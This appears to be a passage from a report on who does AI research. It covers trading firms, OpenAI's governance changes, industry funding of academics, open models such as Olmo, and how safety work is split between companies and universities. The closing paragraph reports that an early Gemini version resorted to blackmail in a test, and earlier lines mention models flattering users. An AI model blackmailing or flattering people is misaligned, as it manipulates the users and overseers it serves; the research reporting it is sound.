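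Minsky nevertheless calls trading "AGI complete", meaning that predicting prices perfectly would require solving every problem on the way to AGI. That may be true, but a firm can earn a great deal from predictions that are far from perfect. It can make its models faster, give them better data or, as Kearns's team did, reduce the cost of carrying out an order. None of these improvements requires a more general model.

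A narrow goal does not always produce a narrow system, though. Language models became general by learning to predict the next word, which also looks like a narrow task. Much of the difference between them and models that predict prices comes from the training data. Text describes almost every human activity, while a record of prices contains little information about the events behind them. A trading firm could also train on text, and would then be doing much the same research as an AI laboratory. So far the AI laboratories have an advantage in this research, and a trading firm that needs to read news reports can use one of their models.

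Some writers also doubt that machines can take over investing. The World Economic Forum (2015) published an argument that a "financial singularity" is an illusion, because people with strange theories will keep influencing markets and other investors must take them into account. This is a better argument against perfectly predictable markets than against general AI in a trading firm. If investors' strange beliefs move prices, a model of those beliefs is worth money, which was Wissner-Gross's point.

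The practical evidence so far favours keeping humans involved in trading. Kearns warned in 2007 that people could sense when something was going wrong and stop trading, while a fully automated system might not. According to the summary of Minsky's interview, Jane Street still relies on human traders on days of extreme market movements, which are often its most profitable. This reliance weakens the claim that a trading firm may already have a general AI, since such a system could presumably take over some of that work, though firms still have as much incentive to build one.

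### Can trading firms afford it?

According to public figures, finance AIs do not have the most computing power. Even if each GPU at Jane Street's Texas site is as fast as three H100s, the site has less than 0.1 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh in the Datacenter* (2026) repeats an old prediction that finance AIs would be the first to become conscious, on the premise that they have the most computing power, though consciousness is a separate question from intelligence.

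The site's 4,032 GPUs are still enough to train a useful general model. At the speed of an H100, they could train the 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier worked example in a little over a week. A run on the scale of Grok 4 would take nearly ten years, or more than three if the chips are three times as fast as an H100. At the rates used earlier, the $6 billion Jane Street is spending on computing from CoreWeave would pay for about eight runs on that scale. Meta had contracts worth $35 billion with CoreWeave, according to The Next Web.

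Jane Street could pay for at least one frontier model. Blockworks reports that Jane Street made a profit of $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, many times the estimated computing cost of one training run. But a developer also has to pay for failed experiments, specialist staff and the next model, and its technology rivals raise their spending every year. Few trading firms have anything like Jane Street's income. Liang brought in outside investors even though High-Flyer was already one of China's most successful funds.

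Skilled people may be harder to get than chips. Minsky described finding, training and mentoring new staff as the main limit on Jane Street's growth. Trading firms can pay very well, and the difficulty of the problems attracts some researchers. Others want to publish or to work on a system that millions of people use. Chan's examples show that senior researchers move from technology companies to funds, but teams of five to seven people are far too small to develop a frontier model.

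### Would a firm keep it secret?

The evidence on profit partly supports Mollick. Blockworks reports that OpenAI lost $6.95 billion in the quarter when Jane Street earned its $10.3 billion. Successful trading can make money sooner than selling access to general models. But Jane Street's profit also depends on its staff, capital and relationships with other traders, so a laboratory with a better model could not expect to earn as much immediately.

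Investors seem to expect more from selling AI in the long run. DeepSeek's latest fundraising valued it at $86 billion, about eight times all the money that High-Flyer managed at the start of the year. Liang controls both companies, and the laboratory, which gives away its weights, has added far more to his wealth on paper than the fund could have earned him in management fees. Valuations can fall, and DeepSeek's does not show that the company makes a profit, but it does show that it is possible to become rich from AI without keeping it secret.

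Trading also limits how much a secret general AI could earn, though it could still make a very large sum in its first few years. A fund that started with $10 billion and doubled its money every year would have more than $10 trillion after ten years. Long before then, it would run short of people to trade with, and its own orders would move prices against it. Other traders would also notice the fund's trading pattern and copy it or bet against it.

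Selling access to a model also conflicts with trading on its forecasts. A laboratory that sold access to its best model would give every hedge fund the same forecasts and lose its own trading advantage. It could instead sell an older model and keep the best one for itself. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because developers routinely test models internally before releasing them.

A firm could hide what its computers do more easily than the computers themselves. A training run on the scale of Grok 4 would take about five months with 100,000 H100s. Chip suppliers, electricity companies and builders would know that the data centre existed, and Jane Street has even invited a podcaster to film one of its own. But outsiders wouldn't necessarily know whether the firm was using the chips to forecast prices or to train a general model. A smaller general model would be easier to hide, since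 a firm could train it in a few days between other jobs.

gentic.news suggests that the first sign of a secret AGI might be a fund that persistently outperforms the market. This would be a poor test. High-Flyer's 56.6 percent return in 2025 was only the second best among large Chinese quantitative funds, and the best returned more than 70 percent. Funds can do this well through luck, risk or a good specialised model.

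DeepSeek is the most obvious counterexample to the claim that trading firms will keep general AI to themselves. It came from a trading firm, and it publishes its models. The example is limited, though, because outsiders only know about laboratories that choose to reveal themselves.

### How much of the research is in finance?

The main counts of AI papers and models group financial firms with the rest of industry, so they give only rough upper limits on finance's share of public work. All companies together produced 11.5 percent of the 2024 AI publications with known institutions, so financial firms produced less than that. Their share is probably much lower, but it can't be calculated from the published totals.

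Financial firms' share of notable models depends on how one classifies DeepSeek and Ant Group, which together account for about 5 percent of the notable models of 2025. If both count as technology companies, none of the 20 leading organisations is a financial firm, though some smaller contributors may be.

No similar limit exists for private research. Jane Street's Texas site gives a minimum for the computing power that trading firms have, but Jane Street has other equipment and many of its rivals publish nothing about theirs. Even a complete list of their chips would not show how much general intelligence research these firms do, because most of the chips could be running models that only forecast prices. O'Reilly's *Financial Singularity* uses a separate term, "artificial financial intelligence", for AI in finance, and a count would need to make the same distinction. That would require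 knowing what the firms' staff work on as well as how much computing they buy.

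## What makes a research group independent

A research group can check AI developers independently only if the developers it studies or competes with do not control its funding, computing access, research agenda or right to publish. A group's legal form does not determine whether it meets these conditions. A nonprofit can depend on one company for its computers, while DeepSeek, a company, had no outside investors when its founder's hedge fund paid for its research. OpenAI has had a nonprofit at the top since 2015, but its funding, computing and the nonprofit's powers have all changed.

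### Five tests

Five questions help to show how independent a group is:

- Governance: who owns the group, or appoints and removes the people who run it?
- Funding: who pays, and could the group continue if they stopped?
- Computing and models: who supplies the chips, cloud services and trained models it needs?
- Agenda: who decides which questions it studies?
- Publication: who can delay, change or stop the release of its results?

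A research group can be independent in some respects and not in others. A professor may have a permanent university post and still need a company's permission to publish. For *Evolving Academia/Industry Relations in Computing Research* (2019), Patel, Rexford and colleagues interviewed academics, company staff and officials about professors with company posts. These professors had usually spent one day a week at the company, but many now spent half their time there, and some four days out of five. Even those who worked there one day a week were signing employee contracts with non-disclosure terms.

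The table applies the tests to seven cases. The university example is the group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that produced *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026). The paper's acknowledgements list the group's funders and computing resources. The professor and the evaluator represent types, and their contract terms vary.

| Group | Governance | Funding | Computing and models | Agenda | Publication |
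|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | Nonprofit board | Donors, including Elon Musk | No exclusive supplier | The nonprofit | OpenAI, which meant to make its findings public |
| OpenAI, since October 2025 | Directors appointed by the OpenAI Foundation | Investors and customers | Microsoft, other partners and its own data centres | Company managers, under those directors | OpenAI; the Foundation can halt a model's release |
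| Allen Institute for AI | Nonprofit board | At first Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft; later also outside grants | Trains its own models on about 1,000 chips | The institute | The institute, which also releases data and code |
| MIT group using company credits | University | Microsoft and two philanthropic funders | OpenAI credits and academic supercomputers | The researchers | The researchers; no company veto disclosed |
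| Professor with a company post | University and company | Both | Often the company | Both; the company may expect work on its products | The company may restrict it by contract |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | State-backed | The state, at least in part | Unclear | AGI is its sole declared mission | Unclear |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Its own board | Donors, grants or clients | Developers, for unreleased models | The evaluator, within the access it gets | Depends on its access agreements |

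A group can be independent of one party but not of another. The Beijing institute does not depend on OpenAI or Google, so it could criticise their models freely, but it would be a poor judge of Chinese state policy. The Allen Institute can study how large models work more easily than most groups because it trains its own. A nonprofit evaluator may have an independent board and no company funding but still need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

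The MIT group states that its funders had no role in the design, analysis or interpretation of the research. This is useful evidence about the agenda, though it comes from the group itself. The group also disclosed that it used company computing credits while studying the effects of such credits.

### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that planned to make its findings public and free of royalties, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for larger models. Microsoft invested $1 billion in return for a share of future profits, capped at 100 times its investment.

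Microsoft got no seat on the nonprofit's board. But it became OpenAI's exclusive provider of computing power, according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*. Legal control of OpenAI had not changed, but OpenAI now depended on one company for something it could not work without. The arrangement lasted until January 2025, when the two companies announced that OpenAI could build its own computing capacity.

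The nonprofit's own expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings reported in WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The research had probably moved to the subsidiary. An accounting professor told WTOP that the filings are a poor guide to whether OpenAI was pursuing its charitable mission, because they don't show whether its products serve humanity.

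Investors gained more leverage over OpenAI in late 2024, when they provided $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless the company adopted a more conventional structure, with shares and no cap on profits. OpenAI's first plan for this change would have stopped the nonprofit from overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, investigated the plan. After discussions with both, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

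OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must consider the interests of society as well as those of shareholders. Its board decides how to weigh them. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. It held about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*.

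The Foundation's control therefore comes from special rights, not the size of its stake. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them, as long as it holds Class N shares. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's original plan, notes that the Foundation's right to remove directors is not exclusive. It adds that safety and security decisions need the Foundation's approval and that the Foundation can halt the release of a model.

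OpenAI's nonprofit gave up some of its authority. Its board alone was to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and that decision would effectively have ended the partnership with Microsoft. An independent panel must now verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirms AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first. *Not For Private Gain* notes that the old structure explicitly put OpenAI's mission above all commercial interests.

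OpenAI also changed the wording of its mission. In 2023 it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The current mission, as stated in OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it mentions neither safety nor financial return. A mission statement is weak evidence of what a laboratory does, but regulators and courts may refer to it when judging whether a charity has kept to its purpose.

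The Foundation also has a large financial interest in the company it oversees. Its shares and rights to shares in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Halting an important model could reduce the value of the Foundation's own endowment. The Foundation might still do so, and of the eight directors listed in OpenAI's *Our structure*, all but the chief executive, Sam Altman, are described as independent. But its formal powers don't show whether it would act. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) was still waiting for the first report that OpenAI owed under the new structure.

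### How common company ties are

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, examined 267 computer science professors, all tenure-track research staff, at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They used websites and CVs to record whether each professor had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies, been funded by one as a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, or worked for one, even as an intern. They coded each answer as yes, no or unknown.

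| Professors | Direct company funding, where known | Any financial tie, where known |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| With a paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The high percentages depend partly on how the researchers treated missing information. They could not determine whether 118 of the 267 professors had received direct funding, so the true share could be anywhere from 29 percent, if none of those had, to 73 percent, if all had. The method probably also inflates the percentages among the known cases. The researchers coded a professor as "yes" if a website mentioned one grant, but they needed a fuller CV to code a "no", so a professor with a sparse website was likely to be coded "yes" or "unknown".

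Professors who wrote about AI ethics were no more likely to have received company funding than AI professors in general, of whom 48 of 83 (also 58 percent) had received it. There is no sign in the data that companies singled out ethicists. But a critic of the industry at one of these universities was likely to have had some tie to it, even if only an internship years earlier. All four universities are elite, and Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the results may not apply elsewhere.

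The 59 percent figure for AI ethics papers with financial ties to large technology companies apparently comes from the same study. The figure is based on only 17 position papers in Nature and Science, ten of which had an author with such ties.

Counts of papers give lower figures because they record ties at one moment instead of over a career. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* traced the funding acknowledged in papers at ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded about 10 percent of them, while public bodies and nonprofits funded 51 percent. The 10 percent is a minimum, since authors may not acknowledge all their funding.

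Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined authors' employers in 58,687 papers on language processing. At least one author worked for a company in 27.65 percent of them, and in more than a third of those from 2024. They treat every such paper as having a conflict of interest, by which they mean an interest that tends to make someone's judgement less reliable. They stress that a person can have a conflict without acting on it. Readers can see an author's employer on the paper, but past grants and free computing are harder to see, and the ACL, the main association for this research, does not require authors at its conferences to declare them.

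Even where journals require disclosure, authors often do not disclose ties to companies. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They searched public records for links between the authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the period each journal's rules covered. They found links for 49 percent of the papers, but only 20 percent mentioned one anywhere. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a link.

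This study is about social media, not AI, although three of the four companies are also major AI developers. It also defines a link to a company broadly. The most common link was an earlier collaboration with a company employee, which many authors may not consider a competing interest. But public records miss a lot of funding. The researchers checked academic editors' CVs and found that public records had revealed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

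Better disclosure would not be difficult. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a reporting checklist on which authors list free computing and model access as well as money, whether or not they think the support affected the research. An ordinary funding statement can miss free computing and model access. The paper discloses that a public grant paid for about $70 of model access.

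### From funding to bias

These figures do not show that company money distorts research. That conclusion requires several further premises:

1. Companies gain or lose from what researchers find about AI.
2. They fund or equip enough researchers to affect the field.
3. Their support changes which questions researchers study, how they study them or what they publish.
4. The changes tend to favour the companies, and other researchers and readers do not correct for them.

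Companies have an interest in the results because findings about harm can lead to regulation or lawsuits. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Companies also treat funding as a reason to doubt research. Google questioned critical research by a group called Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, a rival, had funded it.

The premise about scale is well supported for computer science at elite universities and for research that needs expensive models. It is weaker for AI research as a whole, where public and nonprofit funders support about five times as many conference papers as companies do.

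Most of the evidence that funding affects research comes from other fields. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that company-funded drug studies report greater effectiveness, and that reviewers funded by soda companies are much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an analysis of nutrition research in which fully company-funded studies were seven times more likely than unfunded ones to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

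Company researchers can also affect results through legitimate choices of method. The 2025 paper gives an example from Meta. When Meta's researchers looked for benefits to users' well-being, they accepted results that had up to a 10 percent probability of arising by chance if there were no real effect. A collaboration on the 2020 US election used a stricter standard that corrected for the number of tests. It found that people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6 percent less. The probability of such a result arising by chance was 1.5 percent before the correction and 7.6 percent after it, so the collaboration classed it as not significant. Correcting for many tests is good practice, but the same result would have counted as an effect under the looser standard.

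For AI, the evidence concerns researchers' choices more than their conclusions. Trišović and Sivaloganathan used language models to classify the funding and model use in 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025. Papers with only public funding were 5 percentage points more likely to rely on an open-weight model than papers with no identified funding. Papers with only private funding, which includes philanthropy, showed no such difference, but were more likely to modify or build on a model.

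Papers that acknowledged company credits for cloud services or model access were 3.8 percentage points less likely to rely on an open-weight model, while those that acknowledged donated hardware or time on supercomputers were slightly more likely to. Trišović and Sivaloganathan suggest this is because a researcher can run any model on a donated chip but can spend credits only on one company's platform. The result for credits is fragile, because only 940 papers acknowledged them, and among papers with complete country data the difference shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. It is also partly circular, since someone who applies for OpenAI credits usually already wants to use OpenAI's models.

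The social media study offers some evidence that the changes favour companies. Papers with company links were unusually common in research on why users share false news and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that directed attention away from their products. The pattern does not show that the papers' findings were wrong or that company support caused it.

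The premises about motive and scale are better supported than those about effects. None of these studies compares the conclusions of company-funded AI papers with those of otherwise similar independent ones, which would be the most direct test. Houssard's study of AI papers also gives some reason to doubt the effects, since it found that academic norms remained strong despite the growing role of companies.

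### Objections

Company funding can bias a field without changing anyone's mind if companies choose researchers who already agree with them. In that case, a professor may have received a grant because of a favourable view of the industry that they already held. This is a good reason not to accuse individuals of corruption, and Abdalla and Abdalla say that most academics are well-intentioned.

Suppose that 100 researchers study online misinformation and each writes one paper a year. Half of them blame users and half blame the design of platforms. A company then funds 20 of those who blame users, which lets each of them write three papers a year instead of one. The share of papers that blame users rises from 50 percent to 64 percent (90 of 140), though every researcher is honest and has the same opinions as before. Such a shift is more plausible when funding is concentrated, and in the social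 media study, a tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

If money changes researchers' behaviour, rules for individual grants might help, such as a guaranteed right to publish. If companies mainly choose researchers who already agree with them, such rules would do little, and the remedy would be more funding for other researchers. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, which could help to separate the two effects.

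Another objection is that company ties make research better. Patel and colleagues say the benefits include real problems to work on, large datasets, computing power and skilled engineers. In Trišović and Sivaloganathan's data, papers with a company co-author were 2.7 percentage points more likely to extend a model, even after accounting for acknowledged funding. Teams that mix academics and company researchers also produce some of the field's most cited work. For research on social media, the platform companies often hold the only data.

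Abdalla and Abdalla favour ending the ties between academics and industry, or at least cutting them back severely, and they urge universities to discuss what limits or conditions to put on company money. Severe cuts would lose substantial benefits, but ties that bring benefits can still bias research. A researcher who cannot work without a company's data has more to lose by offending it than one who could find the data elsewhere. Abdalla and Abdalla also suggest laws that would force companies to give unaffiliated academics access to their systems, which would preserve some of the benefits without the dependence.

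Governments and philanthropists also steer research. US defence money shaped early AI research, and Congress later pushed the field towards military uses. Chesterman and Loy define academic authority as independence from both political and commercial power. The link between public funding and open-weight models may reflect this steering, since many public grants require open science. A government agency usually has no product to protect from criticism, but it may want its own country's companies to succeed or may plan to use the technology itself.

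No source of money is neutral, so a field is safer with several kinds of funders whose interests differ. Researchers who study a developer should avoid depending on that developer. Similarly, a government grant is a poor way to pay for research on that government's use of AI, though it works well for research on a chatbot's effects on children.

Company money has also become harder to distinguish from philanthropic money. The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, and by December 2026 had approved another $1 billion over roughly eight months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. The Foundation's priorities include the effects of AI on jobs and on children's mental health. A study that classified funders by legal form would count these grants as nonprofit money, although nearly all of the Foundation's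 wealth depends on the value of OpenAI.

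## What universities and nonprofits contribute

Universities and nonprofits release AI models that outsiders can study in full, explore routes to general intelligence other than building larger language models, and do much of the safety research on harms that companies publish little about. Companies would probably have done much of the technical safety research anyway, but they probably would not have released such open models, because they have commercial and legal reasons to keep their training data private. These models are far smaller than frontier models, and the groups that build them often depend on companies for chips, money or software.

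### Fully open models

With Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released far more than the weights. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the release also includes:

- the exact text that the models learned from at every stage, and a larger pool of 9 trillion tokens from which Ai2 chose the text for the first stage
- checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training
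- the training code and logs
- the code that tests the models, and a program that helps to keep test questions out of the training data

Ai2 also released a sample of 150 billion tokens for groups with small budgets. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on that sample would take about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, by the formula given earlier (6 × parameters × tokens). One H100 could do this in about 625 hours for $1,250.

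A researcher who has just a model's weights can discover that the model flatters its users but can only guess why. With the training data and checkpoints as well, the researcher can look for examples that encourage flattery, go back to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on them, and repeat the training without them. If the flattery disappears, those examples probably caused it.

Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, has used Olmo for similar research. Ai2 reports that Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples from preference training, in which a model learns from better and worse answers. Goodfire then tested fixes that kept the model's other improvements. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes a study of social reasoning, which found that dialogue-heavy writing about people had an unusually large influence on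 this ability. Both accounts come from Ai2, which wants to show that its releases are useful, but other researchers can get the same training data and check the findings.

Open data can also help show whether a training method works. One common method rewards a model for correct answers to mathematics problems. With some models, giving rewards at random has raised test scores as much as rewarding correct answers. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that these models may have already seen the test questions in earlier training. Outsiders cannot check this if the developer keeps the data secret. For Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a version designed for such experiments, Ai2 removed problems that overlapped with the earlier training data, so a higher score is better evidence that the rewards worked.

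*Introducing Olmicro* describes five smaller models that Ai2 released in November 2026. The models have between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters and share a design and a training method, so researchers can compare them to see how an ability changes with size. A similar set of models, Pythia, came out in 2023, but Ai2 argues that language models have changed substantially since then.

### How well open models perform

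Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which reasons at length before it answers, with other models on 16 tests. The table shows seven of those tests. Alibaba makes the Qwen models, Google makes Gemma, and Apertus is a Swiss public model.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 VL 32B | Gemma 3 27B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 87.4 | 36.2 |
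| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 | 78.8 | 22.9 | 0.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 80.1 | 88.3 | 96.1 | 24.8 | 9.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 | 84.8 | 39.0 | 9.7 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 | 55.1 | 31.3 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 74.6 | 70.2 |
| GPQA (difficult science) | 57.5 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 45.0 | 27.9 |

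Olmo beat Gemma 3 on all 16 tests, but Gemma 3 does not reason at length before answering. Olmo beat Qwen 3 32B on seven tests and Qwen 3 VL 32B on five. A nonprofit can therefore come close to a company's models of the same size, at least on tests that the nonprofit chose and ran itself.

Stanford HAI stated that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks, but its own chart doesn't support this for AIME 2025, the only benchmark it names. Olmo scored 78.1 percent and Grok 4 scored 92.7 percent, so Olmo got about three times as many answers wrong. The scores come from different testers, so the test conditions may have differed. Olmo's result is still impressive for a model that cost a few million dollars to train.

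Stanford HAI also attributes Olmo's performance to careful data selection "alone", but Ai2 credits longer training as well in its announcement of version 3.1. Ettinger and colleagues continued the reward-based training for 21 days on 224 GPUs, which raised the model's AIME score by more than five points. At $2 per GPU-hour, the extra computing would have cost about $226,000.

Apertus comes from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre supported the project with a grant on its Alps machine, according to the acknowledgements in *Apertus* (2025). The version in the table was not trained to reason at length, which explains some of its low scores. But it also scores lower than Olmo 2 32B, an older Ai2 model that lacks the same training and has less than half as many parameters. Apertus scores 36.2 on MATH and 70.2 on MMLU, while Olmo 2 scores 49.2 and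 77.1. The comparison does not cover how well Apertus works in many languages, which is one of the project's main aims.

Stanford University leads Marin, another fully open project. Before post-training, Marin 32B and Olmo 3 32B scored about the same on multiple-choice science questions, with averages of 75.9 and 74.5. Olmo scored much higher on mathematics (61.9 to 49.3) and programming (39.7 to 30.8). Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 32B beat both models on all three measures.

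Companies would probably not have filled this gap. In Stanford HAI's February figures, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without training code, and only four had fully open-source code. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* scores Olmo 3 and Apertus at 89 out of 100, and OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast at 6. Publishing training data can also expose a company to lawsuits, for example over copyright. Nvidia has more reason than most companies to be open, because it sells more chips when more people train models. But Ettinger and colleagues class its Nemotron model as open-weight rather than fully open.

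### Other approaches to general intelligence

Some university and nonprofit groups doubt that larger language models will lead to general intelligence. The oldest alternative is the cognitive architecture. Soar, from the University of Michigan, keeps a description of the current situation in its working memory. Rules that fit the situation propose actions, and the program chooses one and carries it out. If the rules cannot settle the choice, Soar treats it as a new problem and stores the solution as a new rule, so it doesn't have to solve the same problem again.

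A professor and a few students can develop a cognitive architecture such as Soar or ACT-R on ordinary computers. Soar flew simulated aircraft in an American military exercise in 1997. ACT-R predicts how long people take to do a task and what mistakes they make, and it contributed to software that teaches algebra in schools. Both systems have been useful, but neither can do nearly as wide a range of tasks as a language model. Companies have less reason to fund research like ACT-R's because its main product is a theory of human thought.

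Brain-based programmes, which try to learn from the brain's structure or copy it, have had much more money. The European Union's Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost roughly €600 million, about the same as the estimated computing cost of one training run on the scale of Grok 4. Its first leader hoped to simulate a whole human brain within about ten years, but the project instead produced brain atlases and shared research tools. Blue Brain, a related Swiss project, simulated about 31,000 rat neurons in 2015. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many.

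LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It would have no goals of its own, unlike the agents most developers are building. It could estimate the probability that an agent's planned action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. At its launch, LawZero had a research plan but no working Scientist AI. It began with about $30 million from donors, less than a twentieth of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

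The ARC Prize, another nonprofit, runs a test and a contest. François Chollet designed the original test in 2019, while he was at Google. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy, but early language models did badly on them.

The contest began in 2024 with more than $1 million in prizes, and that year entrants raised the best score from about a third to just over half. Weeks later, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76 percent on a similar set of puzzles, using far more computing power than the contest allowed. The organisers have since introduced harder versions, and companies' models have made large gains on those too. The prize may therefore have contributed more through the test, which developers use to report their progress, than through the contest entries.

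Companies have also tried unusual approaches. GoodAI and Vicarious, two of the corporate projects in the 2020 survey, did so before language models became dominant. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) describes Goodfire as one of a growing number of "neolabs", companies that pursue ideas neglected by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The article puts Goodfire's funding round at $150 million, although its headline says $125 million. The investment shows that a neglected subject can attract private money once investors see a product in it. It is weak evidence that they will support alternatives to language models, because Goodfire studies and improves existing kinds of model.

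### Safety research

The most detailed comparison of safety research by sector covers five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety or reliability. The language model then assigned each paper to one of eight topics:

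- testing and evaluation
- alignment, or making a model act as people intend
- interpretability and transparency
- ethics and bias
- privacy and security
- policy and governance
- the safety of AI agents
- risks that appear after a product's release

The universities had 795 of these papers and the companies had 383. Many papers also had authors at other institutions, so Strauss and colleagues credited each university or company only for its share of a paper's authors. This reduced the totals to 438 and 255. About 16 percent of the companies' generative AI papers were on safety, compared with 12 percent of the universities'.

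Company papers were cited far more often. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities, mainly for work on alignment and testing. Universities had much more influence on ethics and bias. This division fits the companies' commercial interests. A model that follows instructions is easier to sell, so companies would probably have studied alignment without encouragement. Research that finds bias in a product, however, can damage its maker's reputation or lead to a lawsuit.

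Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for subjects where products could cause serious harm. They conclude that companies "severely neglect" these subjects, which appear in only 4 percent of company papers, but they appear in only 6 percent of university papers. The table gives the counts per 1,000 papers because universities publish more than companies.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
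|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditing and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Universities gave misinformation and medicine about three times as large a share of their attention as companies did. Companies gave accuracy twice as large a share as universities did, probably because customers notice when a model makes things up. The other subjects, apart from finance, differed little, and the numbers are too small to draw firm conclusions from. The searches also missed some papers. For example, the medicine search used only "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper on diagnosing patients that contained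 none of them.

The citation totals are also incomplete. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website, so they probably undercounted its work. They also seem to have missed an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, which would have raised the company's total for all generative AI research by nearly three quarters, so they probably understate OpenAI's influence. Their sorting of papers by topic is uncertain too, because it relied on titles and abstracts, and they name three different OpenAI models for this task in different places.

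Published papers also leave out what companies study privately, so a company with a large team working on misinformation could appear to neglect the subject.

The study leaves out nonprofits, governments and universities outside the United States, so it does not measure whole sectors. Staff and spending on safety are even harder to divide by sector, since companies seldom report how many of their researchers work on it. Individual grants and investments give some idea of the scale. Goodfire raised $150 million from investors, about five times LawZero's initial funding and roughly equal to the $152 million that Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) are putting into a five-year open-model project led by Ai2.

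### What small models can show

Some abilities are hard to study in small models because, as Ettinger and colleagues note, models trained with little computing power often do no better than chance on mathematics and programming tests. They therefore measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer, even when it answered wrongly. If this probability rises from 1 percent to 5 percent, the model will still usually be wrong, but its score on this measure, −log₂(probability), improves from 6.6 to 4.3 bits, where lower is better. (They also divide the score by the length of the answer.) Researchers can then detect progress in a small model before it can solve the problems.

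Access to Olmo is less help in studying behaviour that appears only in a particular company's model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three traits of an early version of Google's Gemini that they did not find in other models. It expressed negative emotions, became confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a highly artificial test. A researcher with access only to Olmo would not have found these traits.

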